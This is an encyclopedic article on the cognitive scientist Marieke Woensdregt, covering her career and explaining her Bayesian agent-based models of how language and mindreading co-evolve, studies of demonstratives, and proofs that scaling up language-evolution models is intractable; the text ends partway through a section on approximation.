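# Marieke Woensdregt: from language evolution research to cognitive science at Radboud University and public criticism of AI

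## Education, academic posts and teaching

Marieke Woensdregt is a computational cognitive scientist and an assistant professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Computational cognitive scientists state theories of mental abilities as procedures precise enough to run on a computer or analyse mathematically. Woensdregt applies this method to language, especially to how people combine language with what they know about each other. After training in Amsterdam and Edinburgh, Woensdregt came to Nijmegen as a postdoctoral researcher in 2019 and became an assistant professor in 2023. In 2025 Woensdregt also joined public criticism of AI in universities, including an open letter.

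On the *About me* page of a personal website, Woensdregt writes that language use relies on several skills. People make flexible inferences, such as working out what "mask-shaming" means when they first hear it. They also consider what a particular listener knows, and they interact, for instance by asking for clarification. Woensdregt has worked on all of these skills, mostly at different institutions.

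### Amsterdam and Edinburgh

Woensdregt took two bachelor's degrees concurrently at the University of Amsterdam from 2009 to 2012, one in psychobiology and one in Dutch language and culture. Both theses, listed in Woensdregt's June 2024 curriculum vitae, dealt with Dutch grammar. The psychobiology thesis, supervised by Judith Rispens, used recordings of the brain's electrical responses to study how people process the variant forms of the Dutch past tense. The Dutch language and culture thesis, supervised by Hedde Zeijlstra, examined a word order in the subordinate clauses of Dutch dialects and why it disappeared.

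Woensdregt began working with computer models during a master's degree in brain and cognitive sciences, also at Amsterdam (2012–2014). Woensdregt was for a time a member of the laboratory of Willem Zuidema, a computational linguist with a doctorate on the evolution of language, and the two gave a talk on neural networks and human uniqueness at a language evolution conference in Vienna in 2014. Simon Kirby of the University of Edinburgh supervised the master's thesis, *Modelling the Role of Theory of Mind in Language Acquisition*.

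Theory of mind, or mindreading, means working out what others see, know, want or intend. Even the choice between "a" and "the" can depend on it. A speaker who says "the house burned down" has judged that the listener knows which house. They would more likely say "a house in our street burned down" to a stranger on a train.

Woensdregt continued to work on the topic in a linguistics doctorate (2015–2019) at the Centre for Language Evolution in Edinburgh, under Kirby, Kenny Smith and Chris Cummins. In the thesis, Woensdregt shifted the focus from the single learner to whole populations and examined how language and mindreading might have evolved together. In the third year of the doctorate, Woensdregt wrote on the University of Edinburgh's *Marieke Woensdregt* page about using agent-based models to explore this question.

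An agent-based model is a computer simulation of individuals who follow stated rules, and researchers use it to see what happens in a population. For example, if simulated drivers on a ring road each follow one rule for keeping distance and another for braking, jams can form when there are enough drivers, even though none of the rules is about jams. Such a model shows that the stated rules are enough to produce an outcome, but showing that real drivers or speakers follow those rules requires other evidence.

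The individuals in Woensdregt's simulations are often Bayesian learners, who weigh each hypothesis by its prior probability (how likely it was beforehand) and by how well it predicts the data. Suppose someone finds water on the kitchen floor, right in front of the dishwasher. A leak has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and a spilled glass 10 in 100, but a leak would put water in that spot 90 per cent of the time and a spill only 5 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.009 for the leak and 0.005 for the spill. If these are the only candidates, the leak is now more likely, at about 64 per cent, because it predicts the water's location so much better.

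In iterated learning, each generation learns a behaviour or language from the output of the one before, then produces the output from which the next learns. For example, a daughter learns a soup recipe by watching her father cook, and her son later learns it by watching her. A step that is hard to notice or remember may be lost by the time the son makes the soup. Small biases in learning can therefore add up over generations to large changes in what people pass on.

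### By stages to Radboud

Woensdregt's first post in Nijmegen was in linguistics, as a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud's Centre for Language Studies from 2019 to 2021. The post was in Mark Dingemanse's project on the "elementary particles" of conversation. The work centred on interactive repair, which means asking for or giving clarification, as with "huh?" or "who?". In *Research*, Woensdregt describes a simulation from this period in which repair and compositional structure (building a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts) helped each other to emerge over generations.

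During the same years, Woensdregt was also an affiliated member of Radboud's Computational Cognitive Science group, according to an older university page. Iris van Rooij, a professor at Radboud, leads the group. Its members study whether the computations described by proposed explanations of thinking could be carried out at all on problems of realistic size, and much of their work consists of proofs about intractability.

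A problem is intractable if, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, every method that solves all cases takes time that grows infeasibly fast with the size of the input. For example, a couple may want to seat their wedding guests at three large tables so that no two quarrelling relatives sit together. Ten guests allow 59,049 arrangements, which a laptop can check at once, but thirty allow about 206 trillion, and each further guest triples the number. Shortcuts help with many guest lists, but under the same assumptions none is fast for all of them. This is a difficulty for any theory of the mind that requires people to solve intractable problems to communicate, since they understand each other in seconds. Woensdregt worked with van Rooij, Mark Blokpoel and others on a 2021 paper about why models of language evolution are hard to scale up.

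Woensdregt spent a year in between at the University of Oslo (2021–2022), working with Paula Rubio-Fernandez and Julian Jara-Ettinger on words such as "this" and "that", which speakers can use to redirect a listener's attention. The team fitted competing models to experimental data and compared how well each explained the results. This tested the models directly against human behaviour, which is not possible for simulations of a population's distant past.

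In 2022 Woensdregt returned to Nijmegen with two part-time posts, as a lecturer in Radboud's AI department and as a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. The research post, under Andrea Martin, van Rooij and Blokpoel, was on flexible linguistic inference, the ability to interpret a new expression such as "mask-shaming" on first meeting it. On the institute's *Marieke Woensdregt* page, Woensdregt describes a plan for a model that is tractable and consistent with the known facts about neural systems from the outset. Woensdregt was by then a full member of both van Rooij's and Martin's groups. As an assistant professor from 2023, Woensdregt therefore worked among people who had been colleagues and co-authors for years.

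Radboud University's current staff page, *Dr M.S. Woensdregt (Marieke)*, lists Woensdregt as an assistant professor in Artificial Intelligence at the Donders Centre for Cognition and the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. These affiliations overlap because the Centre is one of the Institute's six research centres. It belongs to the Faculty of Social Sciences, according to Radboud University's *Donders Centre for Cognition*. Woensdregt works in the Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence department, one of three in the Centre's AI section, and does research in the Computational Cognitive Science group. Besides its theoretical work, the group commits itself in Radboud University's *Computational Cognitive Science* to "critical reflection" on the use of AI techniques in science and society.

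### Teaching and supervision

At Edinburgh, Woensdregt helped teach Simulating Language, Kirby and Smith's master's-level course, every year from 2015 to 2019, mostly as a computer lab demonstrator. Woensdregt gave a guest lecture for the course in 2018 on Bayesian learning and iterated Bayesian learning, and also tutored undergraduates in linguistics and cognitive science.

The first course Woensdregt created at Radboud was Language Processing in Python (2020), developed with Eric Sanders for bachelor's students, many of them from linguistics and international business communication. Woensdregt reports in *Teaching* that Woensdregt taught the first half, on programming basics, and Sanders the second, on applications in language science. Agent-based Cognitive Modelling, a new course for AI master's students, followed in 2022. Between 2021 and 2024 Woensdregt also gave guest lectures in Cognition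 and Complexity, a master's course by van Rooij and Nils Donselaar. Woensdregt shared the lecture with Blokpoel and used the 2021 paper on scaling up as material.

Cognition and Complexity remains on Radboud's provisional programme for 2026–2027, within a master's specialisation that has close ties to Woensdregt's department. According to the specialisation's page for applicants, Radboud University's *Computational Cognitive Science*, students in the specialisation learn to build and criticise formal models of cognition, and can specialise in "critical AI". Woensdregt also led a demonstration called "How 'huh?' helps" at a children's language festival in Nijmegen in 2020.

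Woensdregt supervised several master's projects that grew out of the same research. At Edinburgh, Yiyun Zhao simulated how mindreading and language interact in 2016, and in 2019 Anna Kapron-King studied how language evolves together with pragmatic ability, the skill of using context to work out what a speaker means. Jacqueline van Arkel, a student at Groningen, modelled conversational repair during an internship with Woensdregt and Blokpoel, and the project became a conference paper in 2020. In 2022–2023, Woensdregt was the daily supervisor of Yue Chen, who worked on social norms.

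Chen's master's thesis became a paper with Tibor Bosse and Woensdregt, *Social norms as an interactive process* (2024). Its subject is pluralistic ignorance, a mismatch between what people believe others want and what those others actually want. For example, students may all think that most of their fellow students like to drink heavily when only a few do. The paper uses an agent-based model to examine how this mismatch can arise when everyone is watching everyone else.

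Their population has 50 agents in five equally large groups, from light to heavy drinkers. Each agent has a fixed desire and a belief about how common the five groups are, which serves as its picture of the social norm. At every step each agent picks another and "drinks" in front of it. The amount is a random draw from a mixture of two distributions:

P(action) = (1 − c) × own desire + c × perceived norm

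Here c is the agent's conformity bias, which the researchers set at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.8, an agent acts on its estimate of the norm four times as often as on its own desire. The observer then uses Bayesian inference to infer what the drinker wants, assigns the drinker to one of the five groups, and slightly raises that group's share in its own estimate of the norm.

The researchers compared two ways of guessing. "Simple" agents assume that others drink as they please. "Complex" agents assume that others conform too, which is true in this population. With three levels of conformity, this gave six conditions, and the team ran each condition 20 times, for 5,000 steps per run.

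Complex agents did worse than simple agents except at the lowest level of conformity, even though they had the correct theory of human behaviour. At the middle and high levels, they soon concluded that one group made up the entire population, although all five were equally common, and they disagreed about which group it was. Simple agents made many mistakes about individuals, but the mistakes were so varied that their picture of the population stayed diverse, and in that respect roughly right.

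This happens because complex agents cannot see what norm another agent perceives, so they assume it is the same as their own. They also use their own perception of the norm as the prior when inferring others' desires. If conformity can explain a drink, the drink carries little information about the drinker, and the observer falls back on what it already believed. Chance patterns in the first few encounters then reinforce themselves, and do so faster as conformity rises.

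The result therefore depends on agents being egocentric in that particular way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge further simplifications: desires never change, the groups have fixed boundaries, and everyone can meet everyone. They also kept simple and complex agents in separate populations. The paper offers a possible mechanism for pluralistic ignorance but doesn't estimate how often it operates among actual students. Still, it makes the point that a correct theory of how others behave can mislead an observer more than a crude one, which is easy to miss without a simulation.

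### The Veni project

The agents in that model can only watch and cannot ask one another what they want. Woensdregt's largest grant, a Veni of €280,000 from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), funds research from 2024 to 2027 on how people divide the work between reasoning about others and asking them. The Veni is an individual grant for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. Radboud places the award in the 2022 round, in which NWO funded 188 projects. The University of Amsterdam's *Veni grants for 25 UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2023) reported the results of that round on 3 August 2023.

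Woensdregt's project is titled "What enables fast and flexible language use?". The summary in Radboud University's *NWO Veni grants for research into frontline workers, social media and more* explains the idea with a small misunderstanding. Someone mentions missing a sale because the shop was closed. The listener could try to infer whether the shop has gone out of business from what the two of them know and how the speaker put it. Or the listener can avoid much of that guesswork by asking "Closed for good?" and learn that the shop is only under renovation.

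Woensdregt plans to use computational models and experiments to explain how social reasoning and interaction work together. A model alone can show only that asking questions would make reasoning easier for a certain kind of reasoner. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually ask where the model predicts that reasoning becomes too demanding.

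## Models of how language and mindreading shape each other

Woensdregt's doctorate was based on the hypothesis that using a language requires mindreading, and that having a language in turn helps people learn about minds. If both are true, the two abilities may have evolved together, with each small gain in one making a further gain in the other possible.

*Pragmatics and Language Evolution* (Woensdregt and Smith, 2016), a review that appeared in an Oxford encyclopedia in 2017, uses the sentence "I'm tired" to illustrate how understanding language depends on mindreading. The sentence can be a suggestion to have coffee or a hint that the speaker is thinking of leaving a job, and the listener has to work out which from the situation and what they know about the speaker. Chimpanzees also fit their signals to their audience. In captivity, they gesture for food to a person who is facing them,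 but call out first if the person has turned away. However, a chimpanzee can see which way a person is facing, while a listener can't see what a speaker intends.

Evidence for the second half comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language in recent decades. The first group of signers was about ten years older on average than the second, but did worse on a test of false belief, which checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. Two years later, the first group had begun to use verbs for mental states that the younger signers had added to the language, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved. Woensdregt, Cummins and Smith (2020), in *A computational model of the cultural co-evolution of language and mindreading*, conclude from this and similar studies that social experience without language is not enough to develop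 an explicit understanding of false beliefs.

These studies are about how individuals develop today. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the philosopher Richard Moore, and Andrew Whiten and David Erdal were among those who had extended the idea to human evolution. Other theorists thought one ability came first. Dan Sperber, Thom Scott-Phillips and Michael Tomasello argued that mindreading must have been quite sophisticated before language could begin. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued that people learn explicit mindreading from more experienced mindreaders, and it is hard to see how anyone could teach it without language.

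Co-evolution offers a middle way, but if each ability depends on the other, it is unclear how either could start. A verbal argument does not settle how much of one is enough for a first step in the other, and fossils cannot, since they do not preserve thoughts or conversations. In the doctoral thesis *Co-evolution of language and mindreading* (2019), Woensdregt therefore used simulation to find out under what conditions the process could start.

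### Learning words and viewpoints together

The conference paper *Modelling the co-development of word learning and perspective-taking* (Woensdregt, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) was the first step. It models a single learner listening to a single speaker. The learner can observe the situation and the speaker's signals, but has to infer the speaker's lexicon and perspective. The lexicon is a table of which signals can express which meanings, and the perspective is a viewpoint that makes the speaker more likely to talk about some things than others.

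Imagine a canteen that serves soup and rice every day, with varying amounts of chilli. Each dish has a place on a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (hot), and the two values together are the day's context. The speaker's perspective is a point on the same scale, either 0 for someone who likes mild food or 1 for someone who likes it hot. The closer a dish is to the speaker's taste, the more likely the speaker is to mention it:

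P(r | p, c) = (1 − |p − c_r|) ÷ Σ (1 − |p − c_r′|)

Here r is a meaning (a dish, in this example), p is the perspective, c is the context and c_r is the place of r on the scale. The sum Σ runs over all meanings r′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the soup is at 0.1 and the rice at 0.4, a speaker who likes mild food gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.6, and so talks about the soup 60 per cent of the time. A speaker who likes hot food gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.4, and talks about the soup 20 per cent of the time.

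The lexicon turns this topic into a signal. When several signals fit, the speaker picks one at random, and in 5 per cent of cases the speaker slips and uses one that does not fit. The learner knows these rules and applies Bayesian inference to every possible pair of lexicon and perspective:

P(L, p | D) ∝ P(D | L, p) × P(L, p)

L is a lexicon and D is the data, a series of contexts with the signal the speaker used in each. P(L, p) is the prior probability of the pair, P(D | L, p) is the probability that a speaker with that lexicon and perspective would produce the data, and P(L, p | D) is the learner's belief in the pair after seeing the data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the learner calculates the right-hand side for every pair and divides each result by the total.

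To find P(D | L, p), the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual signals:

P(D | L, p) = Π Σ P(s | r, L) × P(r | p, c)

The product Π runs over the observations, each with its signal s and context c. The sum Σ runs over the meanings, because the learner never sees which one the speaker had in mind.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Woensdregt's simulations. A speaker who likes mild food says "ba" for soup and "ko" for rice. The learner considers only this lexicon and its reverse, starts out finding all four pairs of lexicon and food preference equally likely, and knows that the speaker never uses the wrong word. On day 1, when the soup has a spiciness of 0.1 and the rice 0.4, the speaker says "ba" six times and "ko" four times. On day 2, when the soup has a spiciness of 0.6 and the rice 0.9, the speaker says "ba" once.

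| Speaker likes | "ba" means | Chance of "ba" on day 1 | Belief after day 1 | Chance of "ba" on day 2 | Belief after day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild food | soup | 60% | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| mild food | rice | 40% | 24% | 20% | 8% |
| hot food | soup | 20% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| hot food | rice | 80% | 19% | 60% | 19% |

For the first row, the day 1 data have a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. The total for all four rows is about 0.0022, so the learner's belief in the first row is 55 per cent. By then the learner is already 79 per cent sure that the speaker likes mild food, but only 56 per cent sure that "ba" means soup. The two kinds of speaker divide their attention between the dishes differently, so they use each signal at different rates, which a learner can notice without knowing the words. The learner then uses what it has inferred about the speaker's taste to help interpret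 the next "ba".

If both signals could mean either dish, the speaker would use them equally often whatever their taste, so the learner could not infer that taste. In their simulations, Woensdregt and colleagues likewise found that the learner can work out lexicon and perspective together only if the speaker's lexicon is at least somewhat informative. A single signal that does not apply to everything is enough, although learning is then slower.

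The learner must also be able to represent the speaker's perspective. In the thesis, Woensdregt compared unbiased learners with egocentric ones, which started out 90 per cent sure that the speaker shared their own perspective. The speaker always had the opposite perspective, so the egocentric bias slowed their learning but didn't prevent it. A learner that gave the other perspective a prior probability of zero never succeeded, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

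The 2016 model had two signals and two meanings, as in the canteen example. With so few, the opposite perspective combined with the reverse lexicon can explain what a speaker says as well as the correct combination does, as in the last row of the table. The thesis used three signals and three meanings to make such ties rarer.

### Starting from a language that says nothing

The learner in the 2016 model needs a speaker whose language already distinguishes between things, so the model doesn't explain how such a language could arise in the first place. To address this, Woensdregt put the same learners into a population and used iterated learning. The first generation had a useless lexicon in which every signal could have any meaning.

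In the version that Woensdregt and colleagues published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, the population has 100 agents and each simulation runs for 400 generations. Three signals and three meanings allow 343 lexicons, so with two possible perspectives the learner considers 686 pairs of lexicon and perspective. Each new agent receives 120 observations from one "cultural parent" in the previous generation, who always has the opposite perspective. It then picks a pair at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs, and adopts that pair's lexicon. Because 120 observations rarely leave the learner certain of one pair, lexicons change from generation to generation.

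A lexicon's informativeness measures how often two agents who share it would understand each other. It ranges from 33 per cent, which is chance with three meanings, to 90 per cent, because slips prevent perfect understanding. Of the 343 lexicons, 6 reach the maximum, 7 are at chance, and the other 330 fall in between.

The researchers varied how agents were selected to pass on their lexicon. Under selection for communication, agents that better understood their own parent's signals were more likely to become parents. Under selection for perspective-inference, agents that believed more strongly in their parent's true perspective were more likely to become parents. Without selection, every agent had the same chance. The researchers ran each condition 100 times with unbiased learners and 100 times with egocentric ones.

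Without selection, the populations soon had a mix of lexicons close to what random choice would give, and the agents were not very good at understanding each other or inferring perspectives. Egocentric agents did barely better than chance at both. Under selection for communication, the most informative lexicons took over in both kinds of population. The agents also became much better at inferring perspectives, although selection did not reward that directly.

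Selection on perspective-inference also produced more informative lexicons, but the most informative ones became dominant only among egocentric agents. Unbiased agents mostly kept partially informative lexicons, because these were enough for them to infer perspectives. The egocentric bias therefore put more pressure on the language to become informative. In the thesis, Woensdregt sorts the lexicons into 14 types by informativeness. After 120 observations, unbiased learners could be more than 90 per cent sure of the right perspective with any of the five most informative types, while egocentric learners needed the most informative type.

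In every condition, agents in the last generation had the same innate learning ability as agents in the first. They inferred perspectives better because they grew up with a more useful language. In an earlier model by Tao Gong and Lan Shuai (2012), by contrast, agents inherited their skill at joint attention genetically, and a useful language emerged only if that skill was high from the start or biological selection raised it. But Gong and Shuai's agents could not get better at reading others by learning a language. Woensdregt's model shows that when they can, cultural evolution can be enough for a useful language to emerge.

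In the thesis, Woensdregt also tried rewarding agents for learning their parent's lexicon accurately. Informative lexicons evolved here too. But with fewer observations or larger lexicons, which would be more realistic, this pressure would favour lexicons that convey nothing, because agents can learn those without knowing anything about the speaker's perspective. Rewarding accurate learning is therefore a less reliable way to produce informative lexicons than rewarding successful communication.

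Woensdregt and colleagues cite Moore's proposal that human ancestors had to coordinate more closely once they depended on foraging together, which could have created the useful pressures. The simulations are compatible with this account.

The speakers in these simulations name their topic without considering how the listener will interpret it. In later chapters of the thesis, Woensdregt gave agents some pragmatic ability. Speakers chose the signal that a listener was most likely to interpret correctly, and listeners took this into account. These populations did just as well with much more ambiguous lexicons, which are closer to those of real languages, where many words are ambiguous and context makes their meaning clear.

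Woensdregt then made pragmatic ability an inherited trait and introduced it into populations that lacked it. Pragmatic agents had an advantage under both kinds of selection, but the population as a whole did not become more successful as they spread. Its language became more ambiguous, which made pragmatic ability even more necessary. Woensdregt calls this a "cultural trap" because a population that has come to rely on the ability can no longer do without it.

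### What the model takes for granted

The model's design arguably guarantees the result. Speech is the learner's only evidence about the speaker's perspective, so more informative speech is bound to help, whereas real children can also follow a gaze or a pointing finger. Woensdregt and colleagues call their set-up extreme and say its design makes it unsurprising that learning words and learning perspectives happen together. The results for populations were harder to foresee. It was not obvious that a language could arise from nothing when selection rewarded only perspective-inference, or that egocentric agents would end up with the more informative language.

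The agents are also born with considerable mindreading ability. They know how a perspective and a context lead a speaker to a topic, and only have to learn which of two perspectives the speaker has. The simulations therefore cannot explain where the ability to represent other perspectives comes from. The authors reply that agents must still learn each speaker's perspective despite this innate knowledge, and that a "perspective" can stand for something as complex as a world view. They also propose an extension in which learners have to discover how perspectives influence behaviour, and can apply what they learn from one speaker to others.

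Even so, the model covers only part of what Heyes and Frith proposed. They argue that people learn new ways of thinking about minds from others. Woensdregt's agents think about perspectives in the same way in every generation, with only their evidence improving, and their lexicons have no words such as "think" or "believe". The model is closest to the psychologist Paul Harris's proposal that conversation helps children because it exposes them to differences between people's perspectives.

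The lexicons are also small. Woensdregt and her co-authors argue that three signals and three meanings are enough for their purpose, since these already allow everything from useless to ideal lexicons. But the number of possible lexicons rises steeply as signals and meanings are added. By the formula in the thesis, four of each allow 50,625 lexicons, and five of each allow more than 28 million. The *Synthese* paper acknowledges that Bayesian inference easily becomes intractable in larger models, and Woensdregt's 2021 paper on scaling up focuses on this difficulty. She and her co-authors defend the method because it makes the learners' biases fully explicit, which lets them separate the effects of those biases from the effects of cultural evolution.

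### Testing the theme on "this" and "that"

The models from Woensdregt's year in Oslo are about present-day speakers. In *Language universals rely on social cognition*, Woensdregt, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2022) examined whether people take account of other minds when they choose between demonstratives such as "this" and "that". Every language has demonstratives, and linguists usually describe them in terms of distance. In English and Italian, the choice depends on how far an object is from the speaker. Spanish and Portuguese have three words, and the choice also depends on the listener's position. Spanish *ese* is for something far from the speaker but near the listener, and *aquel* is for something far from both. The researchers suspected that speakers also use these words to redirect a listener who is looking at the wrong thing.

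They built one model for each system. The simulated speaker estimates how long the listener would take to find the right object after hearing each word, and tends to choose the word that makes the search shortest. The team then compared the models with the choices of 200 native speakers, 50 per language. Participants saw drawings of two people on opposite sides of a table with four objects, imagined being one of the people, and completed the request "Now I need…" with a demonstrative. The first study varied where the listener stood.

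A second study, also with 200 participants, varied where the listener was looking. The researchers added "attention correction" to the models. With this addition, the word for near things becomes a better choice when the listener is looking too far away, even if the object is not especially close, and the word for far things becomes a better choice when the listener is looking too close.

Both models have two adjustable settings, for how consistently speakers and listeners behave. The researchers tried more than a thousand combinations and counted which version explained the data better in each case:

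| Language | Study 1: speaker's position only | Study 1: both positions | Study 2: without attention correction | Study 2: with attention correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 55 | 1,013 | 65 | 999 |
| Spanish | 114 | 954 | 83 | 982 |
| English | 930 | 141 | 583 | 489 |
| Italian | 980 | 91 | 545 | 532 |

The first study confirmed the usual descriptions of all four languages. The second clearly supported attention correction in Portuguese and Spanish, but not in English and Italian, where the better model depended on the settings. Woensdregt and colleagues offer two possible reasons. English and Italian speakers have only two words to choose from, so their choices may reveal less of their attention to the listener. The two versions of the model also made nearly the same predictions for most of the English and Italian trials, so the experiment could hardly distinguish between them.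 They planned a third experiment with more trials in which the predictions differ.

Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez continued this line of research without Woensdregt in a 2024 study. They found that speakers of languages with three demonstratives use the middle one, such as *ese*, to indicate that they and the listener are already attending to the same thing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Words like ‘this’ and ‘that’ act as attention tools across languages*. Their models also suggested that general reasoning about the listener alone cannot explain the pattern, and that information about the listener's attention is part of what these words mean.

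## Computational limits on models of language

The agents in Woensdregt's early models can do as much calculation as they need. Since 2020, Woensdregt has also examined whether real people could do that much, and what they might do instead.

### Asking instead of reasoning

The first of these studies, van Arkel's internship project, was *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020). It compared two ways for simulated agents to deal with ambiguous signals. Some agents reason about each other, while others use interactive repair, which spreads the work over several turns.

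The project extended the Rational Speech Act model, a framework in which speakers and listeners take turns reasoning about each other. In an example not taken from the study, a blue cup, a blue bowl and a white cup stand on a table. A speaker who wants one of them can say only "blue", "white", "cup" or "bowl", and says "blue". A literal listener gives the blue cup and the blue bowl a 50 per cent chance each of being the object wanted.

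A pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. Someone who wanted the bowl could have said "bowl", which fits only one object, while no single word picks out the blue cup. Suppose speakers choose each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would then pick the right object. They say "blue" a third of the time when they want the bowl and half the time when they want the blue cup. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue cup a 60 per cent chance of being the object meant. If the speaker anticipates this reasoning and the listener takes that into account, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

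Each round requires going through every combination of word and object, and the listener is still unsure after two rounds. Asking "The cup?" would resolve the uncertainty in one short exchange.

Van Arkel and colleagues used simulations and complexity analysis to compare the two strategies on communicative success and on how much computation and interaction they required. Agents with a simple repair mechanism could be more efficient than pragmatic agents because they needed less computation, although their conversations were longer. Their efficiency depended heavily on the exact mechanism, so the study does not show that repair is generally better than pragmatic reasoning. The comparison also depends on how much effort an extra turn takes, which is greater over a bad radio link than in conversation at a kitchen table.

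*Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) explores whether speakers could also save effort by spreading the reasoning over time, learning from practice which words succeed. Repair also helps only if the listener notices a problem, and someone who confidently picks up the wrong cup does not ask for clarification. Van Arkel's master's thesis, *How do people resolve misunderstanding in conversation through repair?* (2021), supervised by Woensdregt and Blokpoel, went on to examine misunderstandings that arise because two people hold different beliefs.

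### Why models of language evolution stay small

Before people can have such a conversation, they have to learn the language. In simulations of iterated learning with Bayesian learners, lexicons usually have at most four words and four meanings. Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024) point out in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* that adult native speakers of English know about 25,000 to 50,000 words.

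Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?* that faster computers could not close this gap. Woensdregt and Blokpoel (2021) presented the result to Woensdregt's former colleagues at the Centre for Language Evolution in Edinburgh in *Why is scaling up models of language evolution so hard?*

If a lexicon can either link or not link each signal to each meaning, the number of possible lexicons is 2 to the power of signals × meanings:

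| Signals | Meanings | Possible lexicons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 512 |
| 10 | 10 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 50 | 25 | about 1.9 × 10³⁷⁶ |

For the last row, Woensdregt and colleagues imagine seven billion people whose neurons each test a million lexicons per second. After 20 million years, they would have tested fewer than 10⁴³ lexicons.

Such a count does not yet prove that the problem is intractable. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes without trying every order. Learning a lexicon could be just as easy if learners can see which meaning each signal expresses and can learn each link separately. A ten-by-ten lexicon would then take only 100 small decisions.

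Researchers have probably made this mistake before. Many who study how people divide speech, music or actions into segments believed the task was intractable, so they looked for regularities in the environment that could make it feasible. Adolfi and colleagues describe a later complexity analysis that suggests this belief may have been wrong. If so, the regularities may not have the role those researchers gave them.

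Researchers prove that a problem is intractable by showing that a fast method for it would also give them a fast method for problems they already know to be hard, such as seating the quarrelling wedding guests. Computer scientists call a problem with this property NP-hard. No fast method exists for such a problem if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

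Woensdregt and colleagues defined language learning as a search for the lexicon l and the type of speaker t that make this product as large as possible:

P(l, t) × Π P(s | r, l, t)

P(l, t) is the learner's prior probability for the pair, and P(s | r, l, t) is the probability that such a speaker would use signal s for meaning r. The product Π runs over the signals and meanings the learner has observed. The speaker's type can be, for example, literal or pragmatic.

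They proved that this problem is NP-hard, even if the learner has made only one observation, there is only one type of speaker, and both probabilities are quick to calculate for any given lexicon. Simulating a generation of language evolution includes solving this problem, so the simulation is NP-hard too, even with one parent who passes on one word to one child.

Woensdregt and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot run the models at a realistic size to check whether the results for tiny lexicons still hold. They also conclude that even if the results did hold, the models would not explain how people managed it, because people could not do the calculations either.

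The paper considers three responses. The first is to assume that people have magical powers, which the team dismisses. The second is to abandon the Bayesian models. The team is reluctant to do this because the models have reproduced patterns seen in experiments, and alternatives that match this success might also be intractable. The team prefers the third, which is to keep the models and look for restrictions that make learning tractable.

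A restriction can make the wedding problem easier. If only four of the guests quarrel with anyone, the couple needs to consider just 81 arrangements of those four, however many others they invite. For language, researchers would have to prove that a restriction makes learning tractable, and then check whether it is true of people. Limiting the learner to one observation does not help. A restriction that did work would also show under what conditions a full-sized language could have evolved. According to Adolfi and colleagues, Van Rooij and others had already found helpful restrictions for a model of communication.

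*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by colleagues of Woensdregt, also recommends revising intractable theories only as much as needed to make them tractable. The paper, which Woensdregt did not co-author, argues that achieving human-level AI through machine learning is intractable.

### How far the proof reaches

Woensdregt and colleagues cite Woensdregt's doctoral model as an example of such models. Its learners consider every possible combination of lexicon and perspective, so the simulation cannot be scaled up as it stands. It is less clear whether a faster method could exist.

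The theorems cover a general problem that allows any prior and any rule for choosing signals, provided both are quick to calculate. In the doctoral model, speakers choose at random among the signals that fit. If learners could see the meanings and had no prior preference among lexicons, learning from such speakers would be easy. After a single observation, they would only have to link the signal to its meaning. This does not contradict the theorems, because a special case of an intractable problem can be easy.

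However, learners in the doctoral model must infer both the meanings and the speaker's perspective, which may make the problem hard again. They also pick a lexicon at random, weighted by their beliefs, whereas the theorems concern finding the most probable one. Showing whether the doctoral model is intractable would therefore require a separate proof.

The linguist Remi van Trijp of Sony's research laboratory in Paris objected that the paper treats one kind of model as if it were the only kind. His *On Scaling and Models of Language Evolution* (2022) demonstrates an alternative called the Naming Game, which dates from 1995. In each round, two agents meet, and one names an object, inventing a word if necessary. If the other agent does not pick the right object, the speaker points to it. Both then strengthen words that worked and weaken competing words.

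In van Trijp's simulations, ten agents had to name 25 objects. They understood each other reliably after about 2,000 rounds and agreed on the words after 4,000 to 5,000. The simulations took a few seconds on a laptop. In each round, an agent adjusted only about three words and never compared whole languages. Other researchers had run the game with up to 100,000 agents.

Van Trijp is right that the title of the 2021 paper overstates what its theorems prove, and Adolfi and colleagues later described the result as applying to a subset of the models. The Naming Game shows that a population can arrive at a shared vocabulary without anyone solving the intractable problem.

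But the game is also easier than real life, because the speaker points. Adolfi and colleagues criticise models of communication for relying on such clear feedback, since people understand each other over the phone, where nobody can point. When Laura van de Braak and others removed the feedback from models of this kind, agents did no better than chance, even if they could reason in sophisticated ways. The Naming Game may therefore be fast partly because its agents get information that people often lack. However, Van Trijp mentions related experiments with large vocabularies and grammar, so the approach is not limited to naming objects.

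### Approximation and typical cases

A more general objection is that NP-hardness rules out only fast methods that get every case exactly right. People may do well enough with a method that is usually about right, or the languages they encounter may all be easy cases.

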